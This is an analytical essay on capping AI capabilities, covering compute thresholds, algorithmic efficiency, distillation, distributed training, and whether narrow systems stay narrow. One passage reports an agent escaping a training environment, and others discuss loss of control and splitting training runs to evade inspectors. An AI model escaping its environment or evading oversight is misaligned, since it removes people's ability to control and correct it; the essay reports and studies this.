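Narayanan and Kapoor think a capability ceiling is the wrong goal as well as unlikely to hold. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, and consider the usual notion of superintelligence incoherent. They think AI's benefits and harms come mainly from deployment, so rules should target deployment. New methods may arrive suddenly, but hospitals, banks and factories adopt them slowly, and rules can require them to take care when they do.

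One of their examples is a program from the company Epic that predicted sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It looked accurate in testing, partly because its data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. A cap on computing power would not have prevented this, because the danger came from the program's poor performance. A rule requiring hospitals to test such software on their own patients would have caught the problem. They also cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast, and did not limit the trading programs' abilities.

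For deliberate misuse they recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand an attack and recover from it. Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), explains why they prefer it to preventing the spread of dangerous abilities. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, even with an AI's advice. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, and these defences work wherever the advice came from. A ceiling is a single barrier. If a breakthrough makes training much cheaper, the ceiling fails everywhere at once, and a society that relied on it will have no other defences ready.

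Critics also fear that enforcement would keep expanding. If rivals can match the best models within months, a government serious about keeping an ability rare has to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. They cite the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and officials later undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

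This is a strong case against using a ceiling to prevent ordinary misuse, but a much weaker one against using a ceiling to prevent loss of control, because a system can cause harm before anyone deploys it. The agent that led OpenAI to pause in September escaped from a training environment, where no rule about customers would have applied. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly. DoorDash's 25 families of Chinese models suggest that it can spread quickly where the stakes are low. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for a hospital or a bank to reorganise its work.

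Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that American governments have invested far too little in resilience. Resilience requires money, legislation and cooperation among many agencies, and the federal government is bad at all three. A limit that delays a dangerous ability by a few months would be more useful if someone spent those months repairing hospital networks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a mild version of this point, since they think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

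### What a ceiling would forgo

A capability ceiling may deny science the most capable systems, which limits on use would leave available. For example, Kahn reported that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased model in November to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers that mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859. Anthropic makes general-purpose language models, so this was almost certainly a general system directed by an expert rather than a specialised system like AlphaFold for number theory. OpenAI's figures also show that its models began to solve long-standing open problems as they got better at predicting text in general.

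The benefit lost therefore depends heavily on which ceiling a government picks. The draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have ruled out training any such model. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would probably have allowed it, because no general model is publicly known to have exceeded that figure, although his rules for strong general agents might have delayed it. A log-perplexity limit of 0.80 would have stopped OpenAI's models before they reached this stage. A rule that a person must approve the model's actions outside a closed computer system would have hindered the proof very little, since a proof requires almost no such actions.

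Most people who worry about forgone benefits are thinking of medicine, where delays, unlike delays in mathematics, can be fatal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The forecast comes from someone who sells AI, and some of the benefit would come from specialised systems that a well-designed ceiling permits. Carlsmith doubts that such systems would preserve as much of the benefit as Aguirre hopes. If Amodei is even partly right, each year of delay means many preventable deaths.

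Bostrom set out this trade-off in a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith summarises. It considers only people alive today and assumes that safe superintelligence would greatly extend their lives. A person benefits only by surviving both the wait and the arrival of superintelligence:

chance of benefiting = (1 − risk of dying during the wait) × (1 − risk of catastrophe)

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% now and would be 18% after another year of safety research. If development goes ahead at once, a person alive today has an 80% chance of surviving. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year, so waiting a year raises that chance to 0.9925 × 0.82, or 81.4%, and is worth it. Bostrom uses a yearly death risk of 2.5%, assuming that people have about 40 years left on average. With his figure, the chance after waiting is 0.975 × 0.82, or 79.95%, which is very slightly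 worse than going ahead at once.

In Bostrom's model, even a 99% risk of catastrophe doesn't justify waiting unless the risk is falling fast enough. He finds that a delay of a few years at most is usually best for people now alive. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high and that future generations should count for a great deal. He puts the yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe at about 0.1%, so for humanity as a whole a delay is worthwhile if each year of it cuts the risk from AI by even slightly more than that. He expects safety research to achieve such reductions for years, though perhaps not for decades.

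Either way, the argument supports a temporary ceiling much better than a permanent one. The easiest safety research comes first, so each extra year of waiting probably reduces the danger by less than the year before, while people keep dying at about the same rate. Carlsmith thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and sees a world of tool AI as a stage on the way to it. Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban, so even if researchers found a safe way to proceed, Congress would have to repeal the ban first.

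## Whether a fixed limit keeps its force as methods improve

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Five years later it released gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that took about the same training compute and does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) uses the two models to show how much a developer can gain without a larger training run. If a government had capped training compute at GPT-3's level in 2020, gpt-oss-20b would still have been allowed, and the ability of models under the cap would have risen.

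Researchers describe this with effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

If a new method makes training ten times as efficient, 10²⁴ FLOP can produce a model as good as one that once took 10²⁵. A compute cap limits the number of operations but not these gains in efficiency.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) give the best-known estimate of how fast the first factor grows. They collected over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predicted standard texts, mainly from Wikipedia, and fitted a formula to them. In the formula, error falls with more parameters and data, and each parameter and piece of data counts for more each year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of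 roughly 5 to 14 months.

Four years contain six such halvings:

2⁶ = 64

64 × 10²⁴ = 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

After four years, the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would permit a model as good as one that would have needed 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, which is more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. That is a multiplier of 64. At the ends of the interval, it would be about 11 or about 780.

Newer estimates mostly put progress at a faster rate. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) comes from the same group as the draft treaty. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of ability, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold in a weighted average. A reader's comment on the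 LessWrong version objects that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drive the result, because their developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 work, now guesses about 10-fold a year, writing for Epoch AI, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He adds that his guess might be different on another day.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP permits after four years | Time until the cap permits the equal of Grok 4 |
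|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (Ho and colleagues) | What once took 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 6 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | What once took 10²⁸ | 2.7 years |
| 16-fold (MIRI Technical Governance Team, median) | What once took 6.6 × 10²⁸ | 2.2 years |
| 60-fold (MIRI Technical Governance Team, weighted average) | What once took 1.3 × 10³¹ | 1.5 years |

The bottom two rows probably overstate what would happen under a worldwide cap. They measure how quickly developers match abilities that others have already reached, and followers can copy the leader's methods or train on its outputs. If everyone stayed under the cap, followers would eventually have nobody to copy. The fast rates are more relevant to a cap that binds only some countries, or to the first years of a treaty signed while much larger models are in circulation.

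### Gains that need scale

All four rows also assume that an efficiency gain is worth as much under a cap as it was to developers whose training runs kept growing, but some evidence suggests it isn't. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's rate implies for 2012 to 2023. They removed the later improvements from a small Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and found that together these accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

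Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they varied the size of the training runs. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced, and found that its advantage grew with compute. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a modest level of error and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one. Extrapolating to about 10²² FLOP, a typical large run in 2023, they estimated that the switch increased efficiency 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between parameters and text, which also matters more in large runs, increased it another 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain they could account for, which was 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

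If they are right, much of what looked like a steady flow of inventions came from using a few good ideas in ever larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the gains would have been much smaller had compute not grown. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only while there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, a cap alone would eventually stop progress in pretraining. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gains that depend on scale can be much bigger for a developer with a bigger budget. This is a reason to prefer a low cap, since one of 10²⁴ FLOP might lose its force more slowly than Aguirre's 10²⁷.

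A cap could also slow the search for new methods. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some of the best methods look unimpressive in small tests, so researchers limited to small runs might never notice them. In a related paper, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue that spending on compute also leads to better algorithms. They derive that a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete as measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, must grow in proportion to compute. However, their model rules out runaway progress from software alone, which is a common worry among people who want a ceiling.

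I would be wary of relying on scale to keep a cap effective. Gundlach and colleagues' largest experimental network had 29 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth as many as Llama 3.1, and they extrapolated their LSTM results by a factor of about 100,000.

Their data also stop in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. Ho notes that abilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

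Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran something close to a direct test by holding the compute budget fixed. They trained models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from each period between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or 1.9 times a year. Ho's eight-month halving would give a 512-fold gain over the same period.

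If training efficiency improved 1.9-fold a year, developers would need nearly ten years to match Grok 4 within the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. But the test behind that rate used small models, publicly known methods and fairly easy questions, and it left out post-training. Patel and Han also suspect that careful data filtering helps small models more than large ones.

### What happens at a fixed perplexity

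A limit on log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting text, accounts for better pretraining but doesn't restrict gains from post-training. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's reply to OpenAI, gives the example of GPT-4.5, which predicts text better than o3 but scores lower on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability (137 against 149). A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though GPT-4.5 is less capable by that measure.

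In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov measured how much developers of open-weight reasoning models can gain in this way. He took every such model with a known base model and a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. He left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did not fit on his machine. That left 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

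Ivanov measured each base model's log-perplexity on web text, code and miscellaneous writing, all newer than anything the models had trained on, and corrected for their different tokenizers. He then fitted a straight-line formula:

index score = a − b × log-perplexity + c × release date in years

Here a, b and c are fitted to the data. The second term gives better predictors a higher score, and the third captures whatever improves while log-perplexity stays the same. The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores. The value of c is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. For scale, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put GPT-6 Astra four points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in September 2026.

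Over the same period, the best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year:

6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52%

The interval runs from 35% to 75%. If the result holds for the leading companies, freezing log-perplexity would slow progress by about half, and perhaps by only a quarter. The choice of test text made little difference, which partly answers Toby Ord's worry that OpenAI's curve might reflect a growing emphasis on code. Restricting the analysis to one developer's models changed the estimate more, though 52% stayed within the error bars.

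Ivanov is unsure that the result carries over. The developers he studied were free to improve their base models, so they had no special reason to get everything they could from post-training. A cap would give them one, and progress at fixed perplexity could then be faster than he found. Progress could also be slower, because some of the open models may have learned from stronger closed ones, and this source of improvement would shrink if the cap also held the closed models back. Post-training might also run into limits that only a better base model can lift. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) doubt that it would reach such limits soon enough. They find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build still smarter systems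 under the cap.

### More computation for each answer

Developers can also improve a model's answers without more training by letting it work longer on each question. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025), Caputo warned that governments were writing laws around ever larger pretraining runs just as companies were turning to this method. Toby Ord argued the same year that a rapid shift to using compute at answering time could derail governance based on training thresholds. According to Epoch AI's summary of the evidence, early reasoning models gained about as much on hard science and mathematics questions as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. A gain of that size would bring a model trained at a 10²⁴ FLOP cap most of the way to the ability of a 10²⁵ FLOP model on such questions.

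Adding the compute for an answer to the training total does almost nothing to prevent this. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B writes a million tokens of reasoning, the cost is:

2 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 10⁶ ≈ 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Aguirre caps the total compute behind any output at 10²⁷ FLOP, and a million tokens of reasoning use less than a billionth of that. A rule that covers longer reasoning has to limit the compute used on each task, or limit the system's speed, as his second cap does. A cloud company could meter either one, but nobody could meter a downloaded model on a private machine.

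The cost of running a model gives some protection in the meantime. Ord reasoned that if strong performance needs a lot of computation per answer, stolen or downloaded weights are less useful to someone with few chips. But this protection weakens as prices fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about 3-fold. At those rates, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost between $100 and $400 in two years.

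### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation lets a developer stay under a cap on training compute by training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one that exceeded the cap. An early example that Epoch AI cites is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of Google's language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. The usual count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency.

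In January 2025, DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability to six smaller open-weight models by fine-tuning them on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its R1 model. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 55.5% of the problems on a hard American mathematics contest at the first attempt, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. Training its base model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, took roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the draft treaty's cap. Even if the examples averaged 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice, fine-tuning this version would have taken less than 10²¹ FLOP, under a hundredth of the treaty's separate limit on post-training.

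A comparison within the same project suggests that the stronger teacher mattered. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning solved 47% of the contest problems. The same base model solved 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it by distillation from R1.

Aguirre's counting rule would catch these models because it adds the teacher's compute to the student's. Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the 7-billion-parameter model would count as nearly 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and exceed the cap. A rule that counted only the compute used to generate synthetic data would miss most of that total, because most of it went into training R1.

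A cap that binds everyone also limits distillation. Ho points out that if nobody has trained a model beyond 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reproduce that level of ability with less compute but can't reach a higher one. This limit is weakened because models from before the cap remain available as teachers, and because a model can teach itself by reasoning at length and then training on its best answers. Ord saw this self-teaching as a possible form of recursive self-improvement. An inspector would have to count the compute used to generate those answers as training compute.

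### Many small sites

A developer could also split a forbidden training run among sites too small to attract attention. Ordinary training needs very fast links because the chips exchange results after every step. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites average their changes. In 2024 Prime Intellect used such a method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, using up to 14 machines on three continents. The sites exchanged updates once every hundred steps and compressed them to a quarter of their usual size, which cut the traffic between sites about 400-fold.

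Training INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, six times the amount at which the draft treaty starts monitoring. Each machine had eight H100s, half the number that the treaty would require to be in a declared facility. The treaty's limits cover such a run wherever the machines are, but inspectors would first have to find it. Limiting the speed of connections between chips would also offer less protection, because training methods like INTELLECT-1's need little traffic. An open project with volunteers is easy to spot, but a secret one 16 times as large would require months of secrecy from many people or across many sites.

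### Lowering the cap

Sara Hooker raised many of these problems in her 2024 critique of compute thresholds. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed number is likely to fail. She pointed to small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which beat the older Falcon 180B. The gap in compute is smaller than the parameter counts suggest, because Meta trained its model on over four times as much text. By the usual rule of thumb, it used about a fifth of Falcon's compute. Still, a fivefold saving in seven months is faster than Ho's historical rate, and it put Llama 3 8B below 10²⁴ FLOP, while the weaker Falcon 180B was above it.

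Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They write that models trained at their cap will become more capable, "potentially much more", and propose letting the parties change the thresholds and restricting research on better methods. Hooker also favoured thresholds that move, but as part of a broader index of risk.

If methods improve at Ho's rate, officials would have to halve the cap every eight months to hold ability steady. After four years the cap would be about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in about 11 days. To keep the two-year delay that the treaty's hardware limit now provides, officials would also have to cut that limit by a factor of 64, from 16 H100s to a quarter of one. A high-end gaming card has about that much computing power, so enforcement would shift from data centres to people's homes.

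If the cap is lowered at exactly the right speed, users of general models should lose nothing they already have, since a model at the new limit would be as good as one at the old limit. Users of specialised models may lose out, because the methods for training those models need not improve at the same rate. The protein model ESM3 and the DNA model Evo 2 already exceed 10²⁴ FLOP and would need larger exemptions each year. AlphaFold, at roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP on Aguirre's figures, would stay under the cap for about eight years if the cap fell at Ho's historical rate. If officials followed his newer guess of 10-fold a year, the cap would reach 10²⁰ FLOP within four years, and retraining AlphaFold would be illegal.

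Officials would also have to guess how fast to lower the cap. If they cut it threefold a year while methods improved tenfold, effective compute under the cap would still more than triple each year. If methods improved only twofold, officials would be taking useful systems away for no reason.

Broad restrictions on research would avoid some of this problem, but narrow ones may not. If Patel and Han are right about where gains come from, a ban on new network designs would miss most of them, and inspectors would also have to police how people select and clean text. Secrecy may help a little. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that smaller developers gain more slowly when the leaders keep their methods secret, though they still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared.

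Both Stein-Perlman and Larsen and colleagues warn that, without restrictions on algorithmic progress, better methods accumulate unused under a fixed limit. OpenAI's recent history may show what happens when a company applies accumulated methods all at once. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) suggests a mundane cause for the sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain found. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research together. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, because the time gained before the catch-up can be worth more than the time lost during it. They would much prefer to combine it with limits on algorithmic progress.

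### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Researchers could test the disagreement about scale by repeating Patel and Han's comparison with 10²³ FLOP per run, 10,000 times their largest compute budget. Under the treaty's assumptions about chip speed, each run would take about 28,000 H100-hours. At $3 an hour, a run would cost $84,000 and 50 runs about $4.2 million, before salaries and failed attempts. If the yearly gain at that size stayed near twofold, a cap revised every few years would be workable. A gain near tenfold would make any fixed cap obsolete before most treaties come into force.

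Post-training needs a different test. A laboratory could take a base model from 2024, such as Llama 3.1 405B, forbid further pretraining, and give a well-funded team a year to improve it. Letting only one of two groups use outputs from stronger models would separate the effect of distillation from that of other methods. Ivanov's 19 models cannot show how much post-training would achieve under a limit, because none of their developers was working under one. The leading companies probably have much of the answer in their records, but Epoch AI found too little public data on post-training compute to estimate even a reliable trend.

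## Whether a system trained for one field stays narrow

Better training methods let developers build stronger systems under a fixed compute cap. A limit on scope would avoid that problem if a system trained for one field stayed in that field no matter how capable it became. Some systems do, but general models have caught up with specialised ones in mathematics and programming contests, and training a general model on one subject can change how it behaves on unrelated ones.

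### Systems that stayed narrow

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, is about as narrow as a strong AI system can be. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes its chess network, which takes in a grid of numbers encoding the position and the last few moves. The network outputs a probability for each of 4,672 encoded moves and a number that estimates who will win. The only training signal is the result of the game. The network can't answer a question about virology because it can't take in the question and can only output move probabilities and an estimate of who will win.

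Learning chess didn't help AlphaZero with Go, because Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game from random weights. Training took nine hours for chess and 13 days for Go.

AlphaFold has similar restrictions. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that takes in a protein's amino acid sequence, along with related sequences from other organisms, and returns the positions of the protein's atoms. It learned mainly from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out. Google DeepMind later adapted it into AlphaMissense, which predicts whether a small change to a protein is likely to cause disease. So AlphaFold's scope can widen, but only into neighbouring parts of biology. That may matter a lot to someone worried about biological weapons, but much less to someone worried about a system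 escaping human control.

The method behind a narrow system can be used much more widely than the system itself. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that combines a language model with the algorithm AlphaZero used for board games. An inspector could correctly certify AlphaZero's finished chess network as narrow, but certifying the algorithm as narrow would have been useless, since it was later used to prove theorems.

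### General models at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the best school-age mathematicians six problems, each worth seven points. In 2024 AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a companion system for geometry, scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated millions of variants and trained itself on them before answering (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*). Nature Asia (2025) notes that AlphaProof still had limitations with other kinds of difficult problem.

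A year later, Google DeepMind entered a version of Gemini Deep Think, a language model that read the official questions and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the time limit. It scored 35, but it had some specialised preparation. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the company gave it extra training on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, a collection of good solutions, and hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. Even without this preparation, Gemini 2.5 Pro, released before the contest, solved one of the problems when allowed four attempts, according to Epoch AI's *We Didn’t Learn Much from the IMO*.

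An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* finds it most impressive that, according to OpenAI, the model was not built specifically for the Olympiad and used only general-purpose techniques. The Decoder reported that critics complained OpenAI had disclosed too little about the training data and costs, so outsiders could not tell how general the techniques were.

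The evidence was clearer by 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a technical report on the model, gives a score of 42 on a set of six problems, without tools or extra software. Human experts gave full marks to one solution for each problem. The same model solved 96% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software engineering, and met 94% of the marking criteria in a test of legal work.

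| Year | System | How specialised | Score out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Built for formal proofs and geometry | 28 |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | General model with mathematical coaching | 35 |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | General, according to OpenAI | 35 |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | General | 42 |
| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | Language model, the lightest of a family of three | 42 |

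The last row comes from Chen (2026), *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. RedNote, a Chinese social media company, also said it would release the model openly. The gold-medal cut-off was 29 points in both 2024 and 2026, so easier problems probably don't explain much of the improvement.

These scores do not show that a general model beats a specialised one built in the same year. The closest comparison is an informal test by the investor Deedy Das, who gave the 2026 questions to four models. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that all four scored 42, which is full marks. One came from Axiom Math, a startup specialising in mathematics, and the others from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI. The tied scores can't show which model is ahead, but they do show that a model no longer has to give up breadth to reach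 this level.

AlphaProof depended on a general model. Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into formal language so that AlphaProof would have enough practice material. A law that allowed only narrow systems would have blocked this way of building a narrow system.

### A contest specialist loses to its successor

OpenAI made a closer comparison in programming. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) starts with o1, a general reasoning model, and o1-ioi, a version OpenAI trained further on coding for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each part of each problem. Software designed by OpenAI's engineers grouped the programs that behaved alike, ranked the groups, and chose up to 50 programs per problem to submit. The system scored 213 points out of 600, about average among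 the human contestants.

OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, without this elaborate selection process. It scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. In training, o3 had learned part of what the engineers built by hand. When it could not easily check a solution, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' answers.

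Specialising helped at first. On the contest site Codeforces, o1 had a rating of 1673, and o1-ioi, the specialised version, reached 2214. Then o3, a general model, reached 2724, a gain almost as large as the one from specialising. OpenAI had trained o3 with much more compute, so the result doesn't prove that generality itself was an advantage. But a company that was free to build the next general model had little reason to keep refining the specialised one.

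Specialised software can improve a general model's contest results without changing the model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) built software around gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight general model, to generate and select programs. The system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics problems. Only the software was specialised, so the model could still do everything it could do before.

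### Skills that need other skills first

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) uses a puzzle about strings of zeros and ones to identify one possible reason why broad training might help with a narrow task. Each string has 64 ordinary digits and four control digits that select a task. In a simple task, the network must determine whether the number of ones in four secret positions is odd or even. When all four control digits are on, it must determine this for the total number of ones in all 16 secret positions.

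The 16-position task is very hard to learn directly. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that has found 15 of the 16 still does no better than guessing, so training provides almost no signal that it is close.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the hard task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. When they trained another 40 on a mixture of the hard task and the four simple ones, 27 learned the hard task, usually within 200 million examples. A network that can do the simple tasks already has most of the answer to the hard one. If two of the four counts are odd, for instance, the total must be even. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer of neurons solves the simple tasks and the next layer combines the results. Of 40 networks with only one such layer, 19 learned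 the hard task, and they took much longer.

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) applies a similar idea to language models. Its theory assumes that a model acquires an advanced skill only after learning all of that skill's prerequisites. This assumption is not based on measurements of real models.

Broad training is necessary for some narrow skills but not for all of them. Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle fairly contrived, and point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a broad collection of text. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without learning anything else. Even where broad training is necessary, it need not cover everything. The networks in the experiment needed only the four simple tasks. By the same reasoning, a system for proving theorems might need arithmetic, logic and enough language to read the question,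 but probably not Roman history.

### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

A developer could train a general model and then remove what the job doesn't need, instead of training a narrow one from the start. Michaud and colleagues tried this on networks that had learned to solve two separate families of puzzles. To try to keep one skill and remove the other, they pruned the networks, deleting the neurons whose removal least harmed the skill they wanted to keep.

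In many networks the two skills shared neurons. Michaud and colleagues deleted as many neurons as they could without destroying the wanted skill, then briefly retrained the network, which often restored part of the unwanted skill as well. The outcome depended on the random numbers used to start training, and in some networks the skills separated cleanly.

They had more success when they first trained the network further on the wanted skill with a penalty for using neurons:

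quantity to minimise = error on the wanted task + λ × total size of the neurons' weights

Michaud and colleagues trained the network to reduce both its error on the wanted task and a penalty on the size of each neuron's weights, with λ setting how much the penalty counts. A neuron that does nothing for the wanted task adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks its weights towards zero. After this training, they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

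Michaud and colleagues then compared pruning with distillation. In a test with handwritten digits, the small network had to recognise just the even digits, with 97% accuracy. Pruning a network trained on all ten digits needed less data than distilling it. Pruning also produced networks with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, which distillation could not do consistently. They found a similar result for a language model when they pruned Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and retrained it on Python code. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned model predicted Python much better than models they distilled from a larger Llama or trained from scratch.

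However, a smaller model may not be narrower. Michaud and colleagues did not test what the pruned Llama could still do outside Python, which they list as a limitation. They may also not have removed the right parts, because after retraining, a model with components deleted at random did about as well as one without the components that mattered least for Python. Llama does not seem to have a separate set of Python neurons, at least none that their method could find. They mention gradient routing as a possible remedy. Cloud and colleagues use it to steer particular knowledge into a chosen part of the network during training, so that developers can delete that part later.

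Michaud and colleagues offer two possible explanations of why general models are general. A general model might be a huge collection of separate skills, in which case developers should in principle be able to extract the ones they want. Or it might apply a single algorithm to everything, and then a narrow system as strong as a general one could be hard to build.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

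To enforce a limit on scope, regulators have to know what a model has learned, and some abilities have seemed to arrive without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks that small models failed almost completely and larger ones could do. GPT-3 models, for example, could hardly add three-digit numbers until their training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The paper called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

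Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that most of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, then roughly:

chance of a correct answer = p¹⁰

| Probability for each token | Chance of a correct answer |
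|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement looked smooth. They could also make image models appear to improve suddenly by scoring them harshly.

This explains many of the jumps, but it reassures regulators only partly. The harsh score is often the one that matters in practice, since a program for breaking into a network is of little use if one essential step is wrong. A smooth curve would help regulators if they could measure it in small models and predict where the useful threshold lies.

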